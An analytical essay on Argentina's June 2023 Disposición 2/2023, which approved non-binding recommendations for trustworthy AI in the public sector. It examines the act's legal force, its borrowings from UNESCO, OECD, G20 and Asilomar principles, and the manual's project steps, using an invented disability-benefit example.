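# Argentina's 2023 Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector

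## What was adopted in June 2023 and what legal force it has

The *Recomendaciones para una Inteligencia Artificial Fiable* (Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence) are a 29-page manual of ethical and practical advice for people who work on AI projects in Argentina's public sector. The national government approved the manual on 1 June 2023 through a short administrative act, the Subsecretaría de Tecnologías de la Información's *Disposición 2/2023* (2023) ("the Disposición"), signed by Agustina Brizio, the Undersecretary of Information Technologies. The Disposición took effect on 2 June, when the official gazette published it. The manual is non-binding and creates no duty that an authority can enforce, although parts of it read as if it did.

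Brizio's Undersecretariat was part of the office of the Chief of the Cabinet of Ministers, then Agustín Rossi. It sat two levels below him, under the Secretariat of Public Innovation, which Micaela Sánchez Malcom headed. The Undersecretariat dealt with the state's own computing and did not regulate private companies or data protection.

Argentina had no law specifically on AI at this point, as Vercelli noted in May 2023 in *Las inteligencias artificiales y sus regulaciones*, and its one attempt at a national strategy had failed. Officials under President Mauricio Macri had prepared the Ministerio de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia y Tecnología's *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2019) after 32 working meetings with people from government, business, universities and civil society. Vercelli (2023) judged it more a descriptive report than a plan. Its text is largely in the conditional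 ("could", "should") and treats public regulation mostly as a barrier to innovation. According to Vercelli, nobody debated the plan in public or carried it out, and it was forgotten when the government changed at the end of 2019. In 2023 the labour minister, Kelly Olmos, told the business newspaper El Cronista that the debate on regulation was only beginning.

### The recitals and the four articles

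The Disposición opens with recitals, which set out the issuing authority's powers and reasons. Brizio cited Decreto 50/2019, which organised the national executive, as the source of her powers. She quoted the tasks it gave the Secretariat of Public Innovation, including to "design, propose and coordinate" policies on administrative and technological innovation, to set strategic guidelines and to propose regulations. She also quoted a more modest task given to the Undersecretariat itself, to promote research and development of new computing projects common to the bodies of the national administration.

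The first reason given is the worldwide growth of AI projects. The second is the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which Argentina and UNESCO's other member states joined in November 2021. Brizio then cited the Undersecretariat's part in the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI as support for an Argentine policy of "ethical regulatory environments" with a gender and human rights perspective. Vercelli writes that the forum took place in the Czech Republic in December 2022 and that the Argentine officials joined remotely, so their part was probably small.

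Two further recitals are more political. One says "clear rules" are needed so that all sectors of society can benefit from technological development. The other places Argentina's scientific capacities within a wider strategy that gives priority to technological sovereignty. The text does not define that phrase, which usually means a country's ability to develop and control the technology it depends on. The idea has little effect on the manual's advice. The manual repeats it once in its introduction, but treats rented cloud services and the state's own servers as equally open choices for installing a system, provided that the team first checks what logging and auditing the cloud provider offers.

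The operative part has four articles:

- Article 1 approves the manual as Annex I.
- Article 2 approves Annex II, a diagram of the stages of an AI project. Its first page runs from the conception of AI, where a human decides and the AI executes, through the preparatory decisions and the four stages of the AI life cycle to the system's use and impact. The second page sets UNESCO's ten principles against the same stages.
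- Article 3 brings the act into force on publication.
- Article 4 is the usual closing formula, which orders officials to communicate, publish and file the act.

### Why the act is non-binding

None of the act's four articles requires an agency to follow the manual or to explain why it has not, so an official could launch a system without opening the manual and breach none of them. The articles do not name a supervisor, and neither the act nor its annexes mention SIGEN, the internal audit body of the national executive, or AAIP, the authority for data protection and access to information. The act also sets no deadline or penalty and creates no register of AI projects.

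The manual's stated aim of offering "theoretical and practical tools" is consistent with voluntary compliance. In its passage on ethical incidents, a team has the minimum basis for handling an incident properly if it has taken up the principles and recommendations. That conditional wording would be unlikely if compliance were meant to be compulsory.

The rank of the act points in the same direction. Santos, Rodríguez and Mulero (2023), in *Manual de firma de actos administrativos*, a government guide to signing official documents, summarise the categories of Decreto 336/2017. Ministers, the Chief of Cabinet and secretaries issue a *resolución*. A *disposición* comes from a lower tier, made up of undersecretaries, heads of decentralised bodies and national or general directors, and it concerns matters within that authority's own competence. Older definitions, which the Universidad Nacional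 del Sur reproduces, expressly allowed for a *resolución* with force outside the issuing authority's jurisdiction and attributed the *disposición* to a "non-superior" authority. (The law firm Marval, in an English note on the act, calls it a "Resolution", which puts it one rank too high.)

Under the powers that Brizio quoted, an undersecretary probably could not have bound other ministries. The power to promote projects did not include ordering ministries to carry them out, and the power to propose regulations implies that someone else adopts them. The Chief of Cabinet had the authority to coordinate and control the ministries, as the Jefatura de Gabinete de Ministros (2023) restated in a decision of the same year, so a binding text would more naturally have come from there or from the President. AI was also not the Undersecretariat's exclusive field, since the same Decreto 50/2019 had given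 the Secretariat of Strategic Affairs in the Presidency a role in major public-sector technology initiatives and named AI as an example.

The issuing office's rank does not by itself determine whether a *disposición* is binding, though, because a *disposición* can reach as far as its author's legal powers. In the Province of Buenos Aires, an undersecretariat later issued compulsory AI rules for every provincial body, as El Cronista reported in *Kicillof regula el uso de la inteligencia artificial en la Provincia*. Provincial law is a separate system, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an office at that level can issue binding rules if the law gives it the power. Brizio also cited Decreto 50/2019 in general terms in her last recital, which leaves some room to argue that she had more authority than the tasks she quoted gave her, but the *disposición* would still have needed an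 article exercising that authority.

### Wording that sounds obligatory

The language of the text, however, sounds binding. This is true of the recital on "clear rules" and of the manual, which uses the verb *deberá* ("must" or "shall") throughout. Every team member must know and commit to UNESCO's principles. The team must rate how closely its data and models comply with them and keep a formal record of every check. The strictest passage, near the end, requires every service that runs on AI to have, "without exception", a human alternative with in-person attention for people who lack the necessary devices or prefer to deal with a person.

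These passages do not turn the manual into a regulation. A recital explains an act but creates no obligations, and Article 1 approves a set of "Recommendations". Often the "must" (*deberá*) also depends on softer wording. For example, the list of things team members must know follows from a sentence that calls it "advisable" to agree on the project's purpose. It seems most natural to read *deberá* as describing what a team needs to do to carry out the work properly if it has chosen to follow the advice.

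Some of the obligations in the manual are legally binding, but only because other laws impose them. The manual refers to the Web Accessibility Law (Law 26.653) on accessible websites and to the legislation in force on personal data. Public bodies already had these duties before June 2023, and the manual does not change them.

The manual might count indirectly, as a standard of diligence for officials. If an agency's system wrongly refused people a benefit, an auditor or a court might have to decide whether the officials in charge took reasonable care. The manual would be an obvious benchmark, since the government approved it and published it in the gazette. Several of its steps are easy to check afterwards, such as whether the team kept a log and rated its risks. But the officials could reasonably reply that the state labelled these steps as recommendations, that the manual leaves much to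 the team's judgment, and that an undersecretary with no power to command other ministries can hardly raise the standard of care for their staff indirectly. On balance, the manual looks usable as evidence of good practice but weak as the sole ground for finding fault. This is an inference from the text, not from a ruling. Marval's *News on Artificial Intelligence* does not discuss diligence, and it leaves open whether public bodies would follow the recommendations and whether the recommendations would carry any weight in the private sector.

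### Whom the manual addresses

The manual is for people in the public sector who lead innovation projects, develop technology, adopt systems that other technical teams or suppliers have built, or write the technical specifications for buying such systems. The last two groups matter because a state body that buys an AI product may have nobody who understands how the supplier trained it.

Procurement is also the most plausible way for the advice to become binding. If an agency copies the manual's recommendations on logging or explainability into a tender as requirements, the winning supplier must meet them under the contract, regardless of the manual's own legal status. The Disposición does not require any agency to do this.

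Private companies are outside the manual's stated scope, though Marval suggested that they could use it as a voluntary guide. The government's ambitions were wider than the text. Sánchez Malcom told El Cronista that the government intended to apply the manual across the whole public administration and then extend it to provinces and municipalities. She used the term "non-binding" only for the private sector. The newspaper repeatedly wrote that the manual "demands" things of its readers, so someone who knew the manual only from that article could easily have taken it for enforceable rules on the state.

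### Whether it was the first regulatory act on AI

In its official presentation *Recomendaciones para una Inteligencia artificial fiable*, the Subsecretaría de Tecnologías de la Información described the Disposición as the first regulatory act on AI issued by the "National Public Sector". Several earlier acts make that doubtful.

The oldest is Resolution 90/2021. In November 2021 Gustavo Beliz, then Secretary of Strategic Affairs, used it to create an Artificial Intelligence Programme to support the government's Economic and Social Council in promoting AI. A later norm of the Province of Buenos Aires lists this resolution ahead of the Disposición among Argentina's AI measures. The resolution predates the Disposición and outranks it. But Vercelli describes it as setting up a programme inside the administration and mentions no rules in it on how anyone should build or use AI, so the Undersecretariat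 could fairly call it an organisational measure rather than regulation.

The same defence is weaker for the state's chatbot, TINA. Vercelli records that the Secretariat of Public Innovation, the Undersecretariat's parent body, created TINA as an AI-based service by Resolution 14/2022, and that another undersecretariat in the same Secretariat then set its terms and conditions in its own *disposición*. Those are rules about the use of an AI system, even if they cover only one.

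The most serious rival is Communication A 7724 of the Central Bank, which regulates Argentina's banks. The Central Bank adopted it on 10 March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, almost three months before the Disposición. It sets minimum requirements for managing technology and security risks, and AI is one topic among many. The consolidated version, the Banco Central de la República Argentina's *Comunicación "A" 7777* (2023), is dated 1 June 2023, the day Brizio signed the Disposición. It lists financial institutions as "obliged subjects" and makes their senior managers responsible for impact assessments where the institution uses AI.

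The Banco Central de la República Argentina's *Requisitos mínimos para la gestión y control de los riesgos de tecnología* (2026) includes a section on AI, still under its original 2023 version number, that covers much of the same ground as the manual. Institutions must document why they use AI, assign responsibilities, and set metrics and thresholds for reliability. Their risk analysis must cover the training data and the effects on consumers' privacy. They must also take measures against bias, document how explainable their models are, review results periodically and tell customers when a service relies on AI. Both texts use *deberán* ("must"), but the central bank's section specifies who has to comply and is backed by a regulator.

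The Disposición can be called the first regulatory act only by date of entry into force, since the Central Bank's requirements did not take effect until 6 September 2023. The Central Bank's text was adopted earlier, and if "regulatory" means that an act imposes duties, the Disposición does not qualify. The narrower claim that the Disposición was the first of these acts to deal only with AI and to offer general guidance for the state's own projects is better supported.

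## The principles and where they come from

The Subsecretaría de Tecnologías de la Información took most of the manual's ethical content from international texts, mainly the UNESCO Recommendation, which it described as the text with the widest support among governments. It also quoted principles from the OECD, the G20 and a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The main argument it added is about who is responsible for what an AI system does.

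In its official presentation, the Subsecretaría de Tecnologías de la Información named two more sources: the European Union's regulatory framework and the AI for Good programme of the UN's International Telecommunication Union. The manual cites neither, so it is unclear what, if anything, came from them.

The manual does not define *fiable* ("trustworthy"), the word used in its title. UNESCO treats trustworthiness (*fiabilidad* in the Spanish version) as the result of putting its principles into practice, and the drafters probably meant the same.

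### The ten UNESCO principles

The manual gives each principle a short paragraph. For a public body, they amount to this:

- Proportionality and doing no harm: AI does not by itself guarantee that people or ecosystems will prosper. Where a system could harm people, the body should assess the risks and act to prevent the harm.
- Safety and security: the body should prevent both unintended harm and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, throughout the system's life.
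- Fairness and non-discrimination: it should promote diversity and inclusion, and make every reasonable effort to avoid biased or discriminatory results.
- Sustainability: it should keep assessing the system's human, social, cultural, economic and environmental effects.
- Privacy and data protection: it should collect, use, share, archive and delete data in line with international law and the relevant national and regional rules.
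- Human oversight and decision: it may rely on AI for efficiency, but the choice to cede control belongs to people, and AI cannot replace their ultimate responsibility.
- Transparency and explainability: it should tell users when AI provides a service or helps to provide it, and people should be able to ask for an explanation.
- Responsibility and accountability: it should have mechanisms for oversight, impact assessment, audit and due diligence, and protect whistleblowers.
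- Awareness and education: governments, universities, companies, the media and others should jointly teach the public about AI and the value of data.
- Adaptive governance with many parties: a wide range of groups, from the technical community to equality bodies and young people, should take part throughout the life cycle.

The manual uses these ten principles as its working standard. In the copy that the Government of Argentina published online, the team's commitment, its ratings of data and models, and other steps all refer to them. Data scientists must check that training follows the principles, and records of ethical incidents should help the agency show that it has respected them. No later step uses the OECD, G20 or Asilomar principles in this way.

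Some of the ten principles are poorly suited to scoring a data set. A team can judge whether a data set is biased or whether the agency obtained it lawfully, but it is much less clear how the team would score it on public education or multi-stakeholder governance, and the manual offers no indicators for doing so.

### What the summary leaves out

The drafters presented their version as an abridged transcription. It consists mostly of sentences from UNESCO's Spanish text, some of them shortened. The drafters tended to keep general statements and cut most of the specific limits.

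Of UNESCO's principles, the manual weakens proportionality the most. In UNESCO's version, no process in the life of an AI system may go beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim. Whoever chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method is proportionate to that aim, respects human rights and rests on rigorous science. The manual keeps the heading, but the paragraph under it omits these requirements and doesn't address proportionality at all.

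The same passage in UNESCO's text says that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring (rating people on their behaviour) or mass surveillance, and that a human should make the final decision where the effects may be irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. The manual includes neither statement. Under human oversight, the drafters copied one UNESCO sentence almost word for word but left out the next, which warns that as a rule people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI.

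The omitted statements are among the few that could rule out a project entirely. The manual's introduction lists security among the public services that AI could improve, and its data classification covers intelligence and defence. An agency planning to track people through street cameras would find advice on bias, logging and privacy, but no statement that AI should not be used for mass surveillance.

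The drafters seem to have cut the prohibitions simply to shorten the text, and there is no sign that they set out to remove them. They also cut uncontroversial material, such as a reference to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They even cut a passage that would have suited the Disposición's emphasis on technological sovereignty, in which UNESCO affirms that states may regulate data generated in or passing through their territory.

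Other cuts weaken the position of people who deal with the state. UNESCO says that when a decision affects someone's rights, that person should be able to learn the reasons and make their case to a staff member who can review and correct it. It also calls for an effective remedy against algorithmic discrimination. The manual's summary keeps only the opportunity to ask for an explanation. Elsewhere the manual tells the officials in charge to repair or reverse any harm, which helps but leaves it to the agency to take the first step.

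The manual also leaves out UNESCO's ethical impact assessment. This is less surprising in a summary of principles, because UNESCO puts the assessment in a separate part of its text on policy. But it is one of UNESCO's most direct requests to governments. UNESCO asks them to adopt a regulatory framework under which public authorities assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, labour rights, the environment and society. The process should include external review and, where appropriate, be open to the public. UNESCO also asks authorities to assess whether using AI is appropriate at all, and to prohibit uses that would violate the state's human rights obligations.

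The manual mentions impact assessment only briefly, under accountability. Its own procedure includes some of the same steps, in which the team considers whether a project needs AI, looks for risks and tests prototypes. The main difference is that the team assesses its own project. The manual recommends consulting outsiders but does not call for an external review or for publishing the results.

A careful team could still find the missing material, because one item in the manual calls for team members to know the principles "defined by UNESCO", which should lead them to the original. However, the instruction on rating data and models refers to the UNESCO principles "cited above", which most naturally means the abridged version. A team that relied on the abridged version could give a good rating to a well-built social scoring system.

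### The OECD principles and their G20 copy

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities contributed to it, and the OECD Council adopted it on 22 May 2019. Argentina joined the Recommendation as a non-member, together with Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

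The manual translates the five principles almost in full:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality.
- Human-centred values and fairness: those who build or run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as the capacity for human determination.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to understand its results.
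- Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, with traceable data and decisions and continuous risk management.
- Accountability: those involved should answer for the system's proper functioning according to their roles.

Under the OECD's transparency principle, people adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge the result, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The fuller translation includes this point, which the UNESCO summary left out. But the manual measures projects only against the UNESCO principles, so a team could easily read the OECD provision as background.

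The two organisations also differ in vocabulary. *Evolving with innovation* (2024), an OECD post on the principles, explains that the organisation preferred specific terms such as fairness and transparency to "ethics" because ethical values vary between cultures. The Argentine drafters followed UNESCO and used "ethical" as their usual adjective for principles, incidents and the team's written commitment.

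The G20 principles add little to the OECD's. In a statement from their meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, G20 ministers committed themselves to non-binding principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI", with the same five headings (G20, 2019). In the annex to that statement, the G20 supports these principles but only "takes note of" the OECD's accompanying recommendations on national policy.

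The G20 principles are largely a copy of the OECD's, which came out more than two weeks earlier. The manual reverses this, describing the OECD's principles as replicating the G20's. The error is minor, but it could lead a reader to take the G20 text as an independent source of agreement.

### The OECD definitions in the glossary

The glossary says that no definition of AI is universally accepted, then gives one from an OECD expert group. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can influence its environment by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. The system uses data from machines or people to perceive an environment, turns those perceptions into a model, and uses the model to formulate options. These systems operate with different levels of autonomy. Several other entries, including those on algorithms, explainability, and narrow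 and general AI, also come from OECD documents.

The drafters also took four kinds of bias from OECD documents on key terms for G20 discussions:

- Perception bias occurs when the data over- or under-represent a population, so that the system works better or worse for that population than for others.
- Technical bias comes from the technology itself, for instance from an algorithm that works better with some variables than with others.
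- Modelling bias occurs when experts who design a model by hand leave out some aspect of the environment, knowingly or not.
- Activation bias occurs when people use the system's output in a biased way.

The manual's advice on designing models closely follows the entries on technical and modelling bias, but the manual has no separate step for activation bias. This bias would occur, for example, if inspectors received fraud scores for the whole country but acted on them only in poor neighbourhoods. Checking the data and the model would not reveal it, because it enters when officials use the scores.

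The OECD has since changed both its definition of an AI system and its principles. It revised the definition on 8 November 2023, five months after the Disposición. The current OECD Recommendation defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The outputs now include "content", which makes clear that the definition covers generative AI, and the definition allows for some systems continuing to adapt after deployment. An agency that copied the manual's older definition into a tender might have to argue that it covers a text generator.

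The OECD revised the principles on 3 May 2024. It added references to misinformation, misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose, and referred explicitly to environmental sustainability. It also asked for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, and moved traceability and risk management to the principle of accountability. The OECD's description of the AI life cycle now includes retiring a system, whereas the manual's four stages end with operation and maintenance. According to the OECD, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles by 2024.

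### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held the Asilomar conference in January 2017. The conference produced 23 principles, grouped into research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The manual cites twelve of them, starting with two on research culture, which encourage cooperation between developers and discourage cutting corners on safety.

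The drafters then wrongly listed six principles, nos. 11 to 16, as long-term difficulties: human values, personal privacy, liberty and privacy, shared benefit, shared prosperity, and human control. *FLI's Asilomar AI Principles* (2019), a web summary of the list, places all six in the preceding group, along with safety matters such as explaining failures. The long-term group consists of nos. 19 to 23: capability caution, importance, risks, recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself), and common good. These mainly concern catastrophic and existential dangers from AI.

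The manual quotes none of those five. Someone who knew the Asilomar list only from the manual would think that its long-term concerns were privacy and sharing the benefits of AI. The selection misrepresents the source, though this probably makes little difference to a team building a chatbot for a ministry. The manual also omits no. 8, on explaining the use of AI in judicial systems, which seems more relevant to the public sector than some of the principles it includes.

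The manual includes principle no. 10, on value alignment, which says that designers of highly autonomous systems should ensure that the systems' goals and behaviour match human values throughout their operation. It does not develop the idea. Its later discussion of alignment covers the risk that the people giving instructions may have intentions at odds with the common good, and recommends controls that identify who is responsible. That is a different problem, because a system can pursue the wrong goal even when its operators mean well. The closest the manual comes to addressing this possibility is its advice to test whether a prototype's results match the design's expectations and to monitor the model afterwards.

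### Narrow and general AI

The Recommendations' description of AI sets up their argument about responsibility. They classed most systems in use as "narrow" or "weak" AI, competent at one kind of task, such as processing text. According to the glossary, narrow AI cannot adapt to new situations without reprogramming. "General" or "strong" AI would be equivalent to human intelligence and existed only in theory. The Recommendations described multimodal systems, which combine types of data such as text and images, as a step towards it.

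The Recommendations called any forecast about general AI speculative, but also predicted that it would not arrive in the short term. Their main reason was that machines lack consciousness, for which they cited the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. They added that people have self-determination, emotions and a body sensitive to its surroundings.

This reasoning is a weak basis for a forecast. The glossary defines general AI mostly by abilities such as learning, generalising and solving problems across many fields, which may not require consciousness. Its description of narrow AI is also out of date. General-purpose models now handle text, speech and images together, and AI agents carry out long and varied tasks without anyone reprogramming them for each one.

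### The argument that AI executes and people decide

The argument itself runs as follows:

1. An organisation that contracts out a technology service hands over the execution of tasks but keeps the responsibility for getting them done.
2. Using an AI algorithm also transfers execution and not responsibility.
3. AI acts without any intention of its own and only in reaction to a request from a person, who has decided to program, train and deploy it for a specific use.
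4. An algorithm therefore lacks the agency to make decisions freely.
5. Legal responsibility for a decision requires discernment, intention and freedom, which the drafters attribute to people.
6. The decision, and with it the responsibility, must therefore rest with a person.

The drafters wanted to discourage people from treating software as a person because they thought doing so could complicate regulation and misplace blame. Their conclusion is reasonable, and SIGEN later restated it, but their premise that AI only reacts to requests is much more doubtful.

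When an agency hires a contractor, it still has to answer to the public for the service, even though the contractor has intentions and makes many decisions the agency never sees. The agency should therefore also remain responsible when it delegates work to software, whether or not the software "decides" anything.

AI agents make the premise hard to defend. An official can give an agent a goal, and the agent can then work for hours, choosing its own steps and tools. It reacts to a request only in the sense that somebody started it. The Recommendations dismiss talk of algorithms making "decisions" as colloquial, but the OECD definition in their glossary lists decisions among the outputs of AI systems. They also quote Asilomar principle no. 16, which says that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI.

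Relying on the premise could even weaken accountability. If software cannot be responsible, it does not follow that a particular person is, since nobody might be. If responsibility depends on having made the decision, an official could answer a complaint by arguing that no person chose the step that caused the damage.

One could reply that the decision that counts is the decision to deploy the system. The manual's wording allows this reading, and the argument then works for agents too, but it no longer shows that a person decides each case. The manual allows systems to answer standard requests automatically while people check that the process runs correctly, so many individual cases would involve no human decision.

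UNESCO offers a firmer basis for assigning responsibility in a paragraph that the manual's summary omits. UNESCO says states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed to natural persons or existing legal entities. Because this is a rule about how to assign responsibility, it does not depend on whether AI has intentions or agency. It also covers public bodies, while the manual's argument refers only to people. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by a system may well find it more useful to hold the public body responsible than to identify one official.

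The comparison with contracting is limited because an AI system cannot bear a penalty as a contractor can, by paying compensation or losing future work. The whole burden therefore falls on the people and organisations around it. It also seems fair to blame an official only if they had a real chance to understand the system and intervene. An official can examine a single classification before acting on it, but when an agent has taken hundreds of steps, the final result may show little about how it was reached. The manual's advice on logs and on results that operators can understand would help, but the manual has no explicit provision for stopping a system in the middle of a task.

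## What the manual asks a project team to do

The Subsecretaría de Tecnologías de la Información arranged the manual's advice in the order a team would need it: decisions before the AI life cycle (the pre-cycle), the four stages of the life cycle, and duties that continue afterwards. In an invented example, a national agency receives 10,000 applications a month for a disability benefit, and its officers take weeks to get through them. The director wants software that would read each application and put it in one of three queues: ready for a decision, documents missing, or full medical review.

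Argentina has real systems that are fairly similar. Antik's *Informe nacional de Argentina*, a survey of algorithmic decisions in public administration, lists semi-automated systems that the social security agency, ANSES, uses to grant some benefits. In May 2026, a national council on social policy published rules for a system that uses AI and data matching to prevent irregularities in social benefits (El Cronista, 2026).

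### Before the life cycle

The agency starts by forming a team. The manual recommends people with varied knowledge and experience, partly because they are more likely to notice bias, and suggests consulting outsiders such as universities, civil society groups and ethics specialists. It later calls for skills in data science, infrastructure, information security, web accessibility and agile methods (developing software in short cycles of testing and correction). This project would also need benefits officers, a doctor and a lawyer. That is a lot for a small agency, and the manual suggests getting help from other public authorities only with security and web accessibility.

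The team then finds out what the agency's staff know about AI, including its ethics, and fills the gaps with talks and training. One stated purpose is to lower resistance to the technology. Lowering resistance could be a mistake here if the officers who object are the ones who know why files get stuck. But officials do need training. Antik judges their knowledge of these tools generally insufficient, and often superficial even among those in charge of introducing them. The national technology office's AI course had trained 184 people since 2022, according to the Subsecretaría de Tecnologías de la Información.

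Next, the team asks whether simpler software would solve the problem. Suppose it finds that 60% of the delay comes from missing documents. A web form that rejects incomplete applications would fix most of that without AI. The remaining delay comes from reading long medical reports, which ordinary software does badly, so the team narrows the AI project to that task. This question is probably the most useful in the manual, because it can shrink or end a project before the agency has spent much on it.

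The team also has to choose between two models of adoption:

- Under the automation model, software replaces human work on repetitive tasks. It suits standard requests that always arrive with the same type of data. People still check that the process runs correctly, watch for a decline in the algorithm's performance and look out for new kinds of request.
- Under the human-machine model, also called "augmented intelligence" or "human in the loop", software does the large-scale analysis and people use the results to decide, or ask for more analysis first.

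The manual's main test for automation is whether the requests are standard enough. The test doesn't include how much a person could lose from a mistake, although the next step links human control to risk.

The law may limit which model the team can choose. Article 20 of the Personal Data Protection Law (Law 25.326), as Antik summarises it, voids any administrative act that assesses human conduct solely on the basis of automated profiling. It is unclear whether the article would apply here, because assessing a disability may not count as assessing conduct. But Antik concludes that Argentine law in general does not authorise individual algorithmic decisions without human intervention, even though agencies already automate some simple acts, such as traffic fines. The manual leaves the survey of applicable law to stage 1, after the team has chosen its model, but the team would do better to ask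 its lawyer before choosing.

The hypothetical team chooses the human-machine model. The software will suggest a queue and show the reasons for it, and an officer will confirm or change the suggestion. Some clerks will no longer sort files by hand, so the agency must plan their retraining and redeployment before the change begins.

Last, the team decides the software's intended use and how people will control it. The team writes down that the software may sort applications but may not refuse them or search for fraud. The manual says riskier uses need more control, but its only example is cybersecurity, and it does not list high-risk uses. The team has to work out for itself that sorting can do harm even when an officer makes every final decision, because a person in the wrong queue may wait months for money.

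### The premortem

In a premortem, the team imagines that the project has already failed and works out why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasted this with the usual session, in which people ask what might go wrong.

Each member of the team looks for causes and then shares them with the others. Together they classify the causes by likelihood and impact, select the most likely "and/or" the most harmful, and name them. For each one they decide whether to accept, mitigate, eliminate or transfer the risk. The manual does not prescribe a scale, so the invented team scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

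| Imagined cause of failure | Likelihood | Impact | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Old habits": officers used to send too many psychiatric cases to full medical review, and the model learned to do the same | 4 | 4 | Mitigate: correct the training data and compare error rates between groups |
| "Silent refusal": applications marked "documents missing" expire after 60 days although nobody has read them | 2 | 5 | Eliminate: remove the automatic expiry |
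| "Cloud failure": the provider's service goes down for several days and sorting stops | 3 | 2 | Transfer: make the provider pay for the officers' overtime |

Because the manual says "and/or", a cause can qualify on impact alone. Many teams instead multiply the two scores, which here gives 16, 10 and 6. With a cut-off of 12, the team would then ignore "silent refusal", the cause that would hurt applicants most.

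Transferring a risk is in some tension with the manual's argument that an agency can hand over tasks but not responsibility. The contract would shift the cost of the overtime, but applicants would still wait. The team might do better to keep a plan for sorting by hand.

The manual also sets no limit on the risks that a team may accept. A team could accept the risk of "old habits" because correcting the data is expensive, even though the applicants would bear the harm.

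### Stage 1: data and models

The life cycle begins when the team agrees on the project's purpose. Every member should know the UNESCO principles, which are the standard throughout, as well as the project's social impact, its risks, the relevant law and their own role. The team formally appoints someone to keep the project going. It also lists the types of people the service is for, and the manual recommends at least one representative of each. For this benefit, the list would include people with physical, sensory, intellectual and psychiatric disabilities, and relatives who apply on someone else's behalf.

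The team then sorts its data into four classes: confidential (such as intelligence or defence data), personal, internal and public. The manual gives these classes only as an example, so the team can add others. It should add a stricter class for medical records, because a psychiatric diagnosis and a home address both fall under "personal".

Training data can come from three sources:

- Internet data are the cheapest, but they are often inaccurate or biased, and someone may own the rights to them.
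- The organisation's own data require checks on confidentiality, rights of use, consent and the possibility of anonymising them.
- Data from third parties require similar checks, plus a record of how the team obtained them and turned them into training data.

The invented agency would train the software on its own past files. People submitted those files to obtain a benefit, so the team must check whether it may also use them for training. The files also record what officers decided, which may differ from what they should have decided. The manual covers this problem only in general terms, with an instruction to verify that data reflect the reality they are meant to represent.

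This advice assumes that the team trains its own model. An agency today would more likely buy a general language model already trained by a supplier, largely on internet text. The manual's scope includes bought systems, but it has no advice on what to ask a supplier about training data. This is a serious omission, because Antik reports that Argentine public bodies buy most of their systems from private companies, which often keep critical parts closed to them.

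The model must be explainable. Its operators should understand how it reached a result well enough to make a decision and explain it to the person affected. For example, a note that two medical reports give conflicting diagnoses might be enough if that was really why the model selected the queue, but a score of 0.73 alone would not be.

### Stage 2: signatures, tests and ratings

After their training, team members write and sign their commitments in an ethical commitment record (*acta de compromiso ético*). The manual presents this as the way to validate the team's ethical knowledge, although signing the record does not prove that a member has that knowledge. The record could still be useful later, since a member would struggle to deny knowing about a risk listed in it. The manual provides no template and does not say what happens if someone breaks the commitment.

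The team then tests a prototype under conditions close to real use. It invites at least one person from each user profile and watches for bias, unexpected results and explanations that people do not understand. For the benefit software, a blind applicant might find that the screen reader skips the explanation, or an officer might misunderstand "full medical review".

One person per profile is enough to find problems like these, but far too few to detect statistical bias. Suppose the model puts 20% of psychiatric cases in the wrong queue, compared with 5% of other cases. A single tester with a psychiatric condition would have an 80% chance of being put in the right queue, and even a wrong result would not reveal a pattern. If the team ran 200 past files from each group through the model and knew the correct queue for each, it would expect about 40 errors in the psychiatric files and 10 in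 the others. The manual allows more testing than its minimum, but it does not call for this comparison.

Finally, the team rates how closely the data and the models follow the UNESCO principles, using a scale such as a traffic light or a score from one to five. The team must keep a formal record of every check so that auditors can trace it.

### What happens after a bad rating

The manual does not say that any rating stops a system from going live. If the benefit software gets a red light for fairness, the agency can record the rating and launch anyway. The manual comes closest to setting a barrier when it tells teams to validate training data before deployment, which implies that data can fail. But it does not define failure or say whether five is the best or worst score.

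The team also rates its own work. Its data scientists assess the data, and the manual recommends that the whole team attend the prototype tests. People who have spent a year on a project have a reason to rate it amber rather than red. The manual mentions audit bodies and an ethics committee, "if there is one", but only as bodies that the person in charge must answer to. Antik found that no body had the specific task of auditing public algorithms, and that the state's general auditors usually lacked the technical skills.

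The team does not have to publish the results either. Stage 1 includes an item on documenting and sharing the experience so that the organisation can learn from it, but an internal workshop would satisfy that. The manual also does not tell teams to enter their systems in a catalogue. These omissions are odd given that Sánchez Malcolm, the Secretary of Public Innovation, told El Cronista that the guide grew out of the need for a catalogue of the AI systems the state was using.

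In the manual's defence, a general guide has to leave thresholds to each agency, because a score that should stop a benefit system might be tolerable in a chatbot that gives office opening hours. Sánchez Malcolm also said that agencies work autonomously and that her office had no power to veto their projects.

This is a good reason not to set a national pass mark, but the manual could still have told each agency to set its own without losing flexibility. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, but says that organisations should define a reasonable level where no guidelines exist. It adds that if the risks are unacceptable, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them.

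A government with more authority over its agencies can require an assessment. Canada requires federal departments that automate decisions to complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines which of four impact levels a system falls into. If the invented project scored 95 points, or 56%, it would be at level III, "high impact". Earning at least 80% of the points for mitigation reduces the risk score by 15%, which would bring the project down to 48% and level II.

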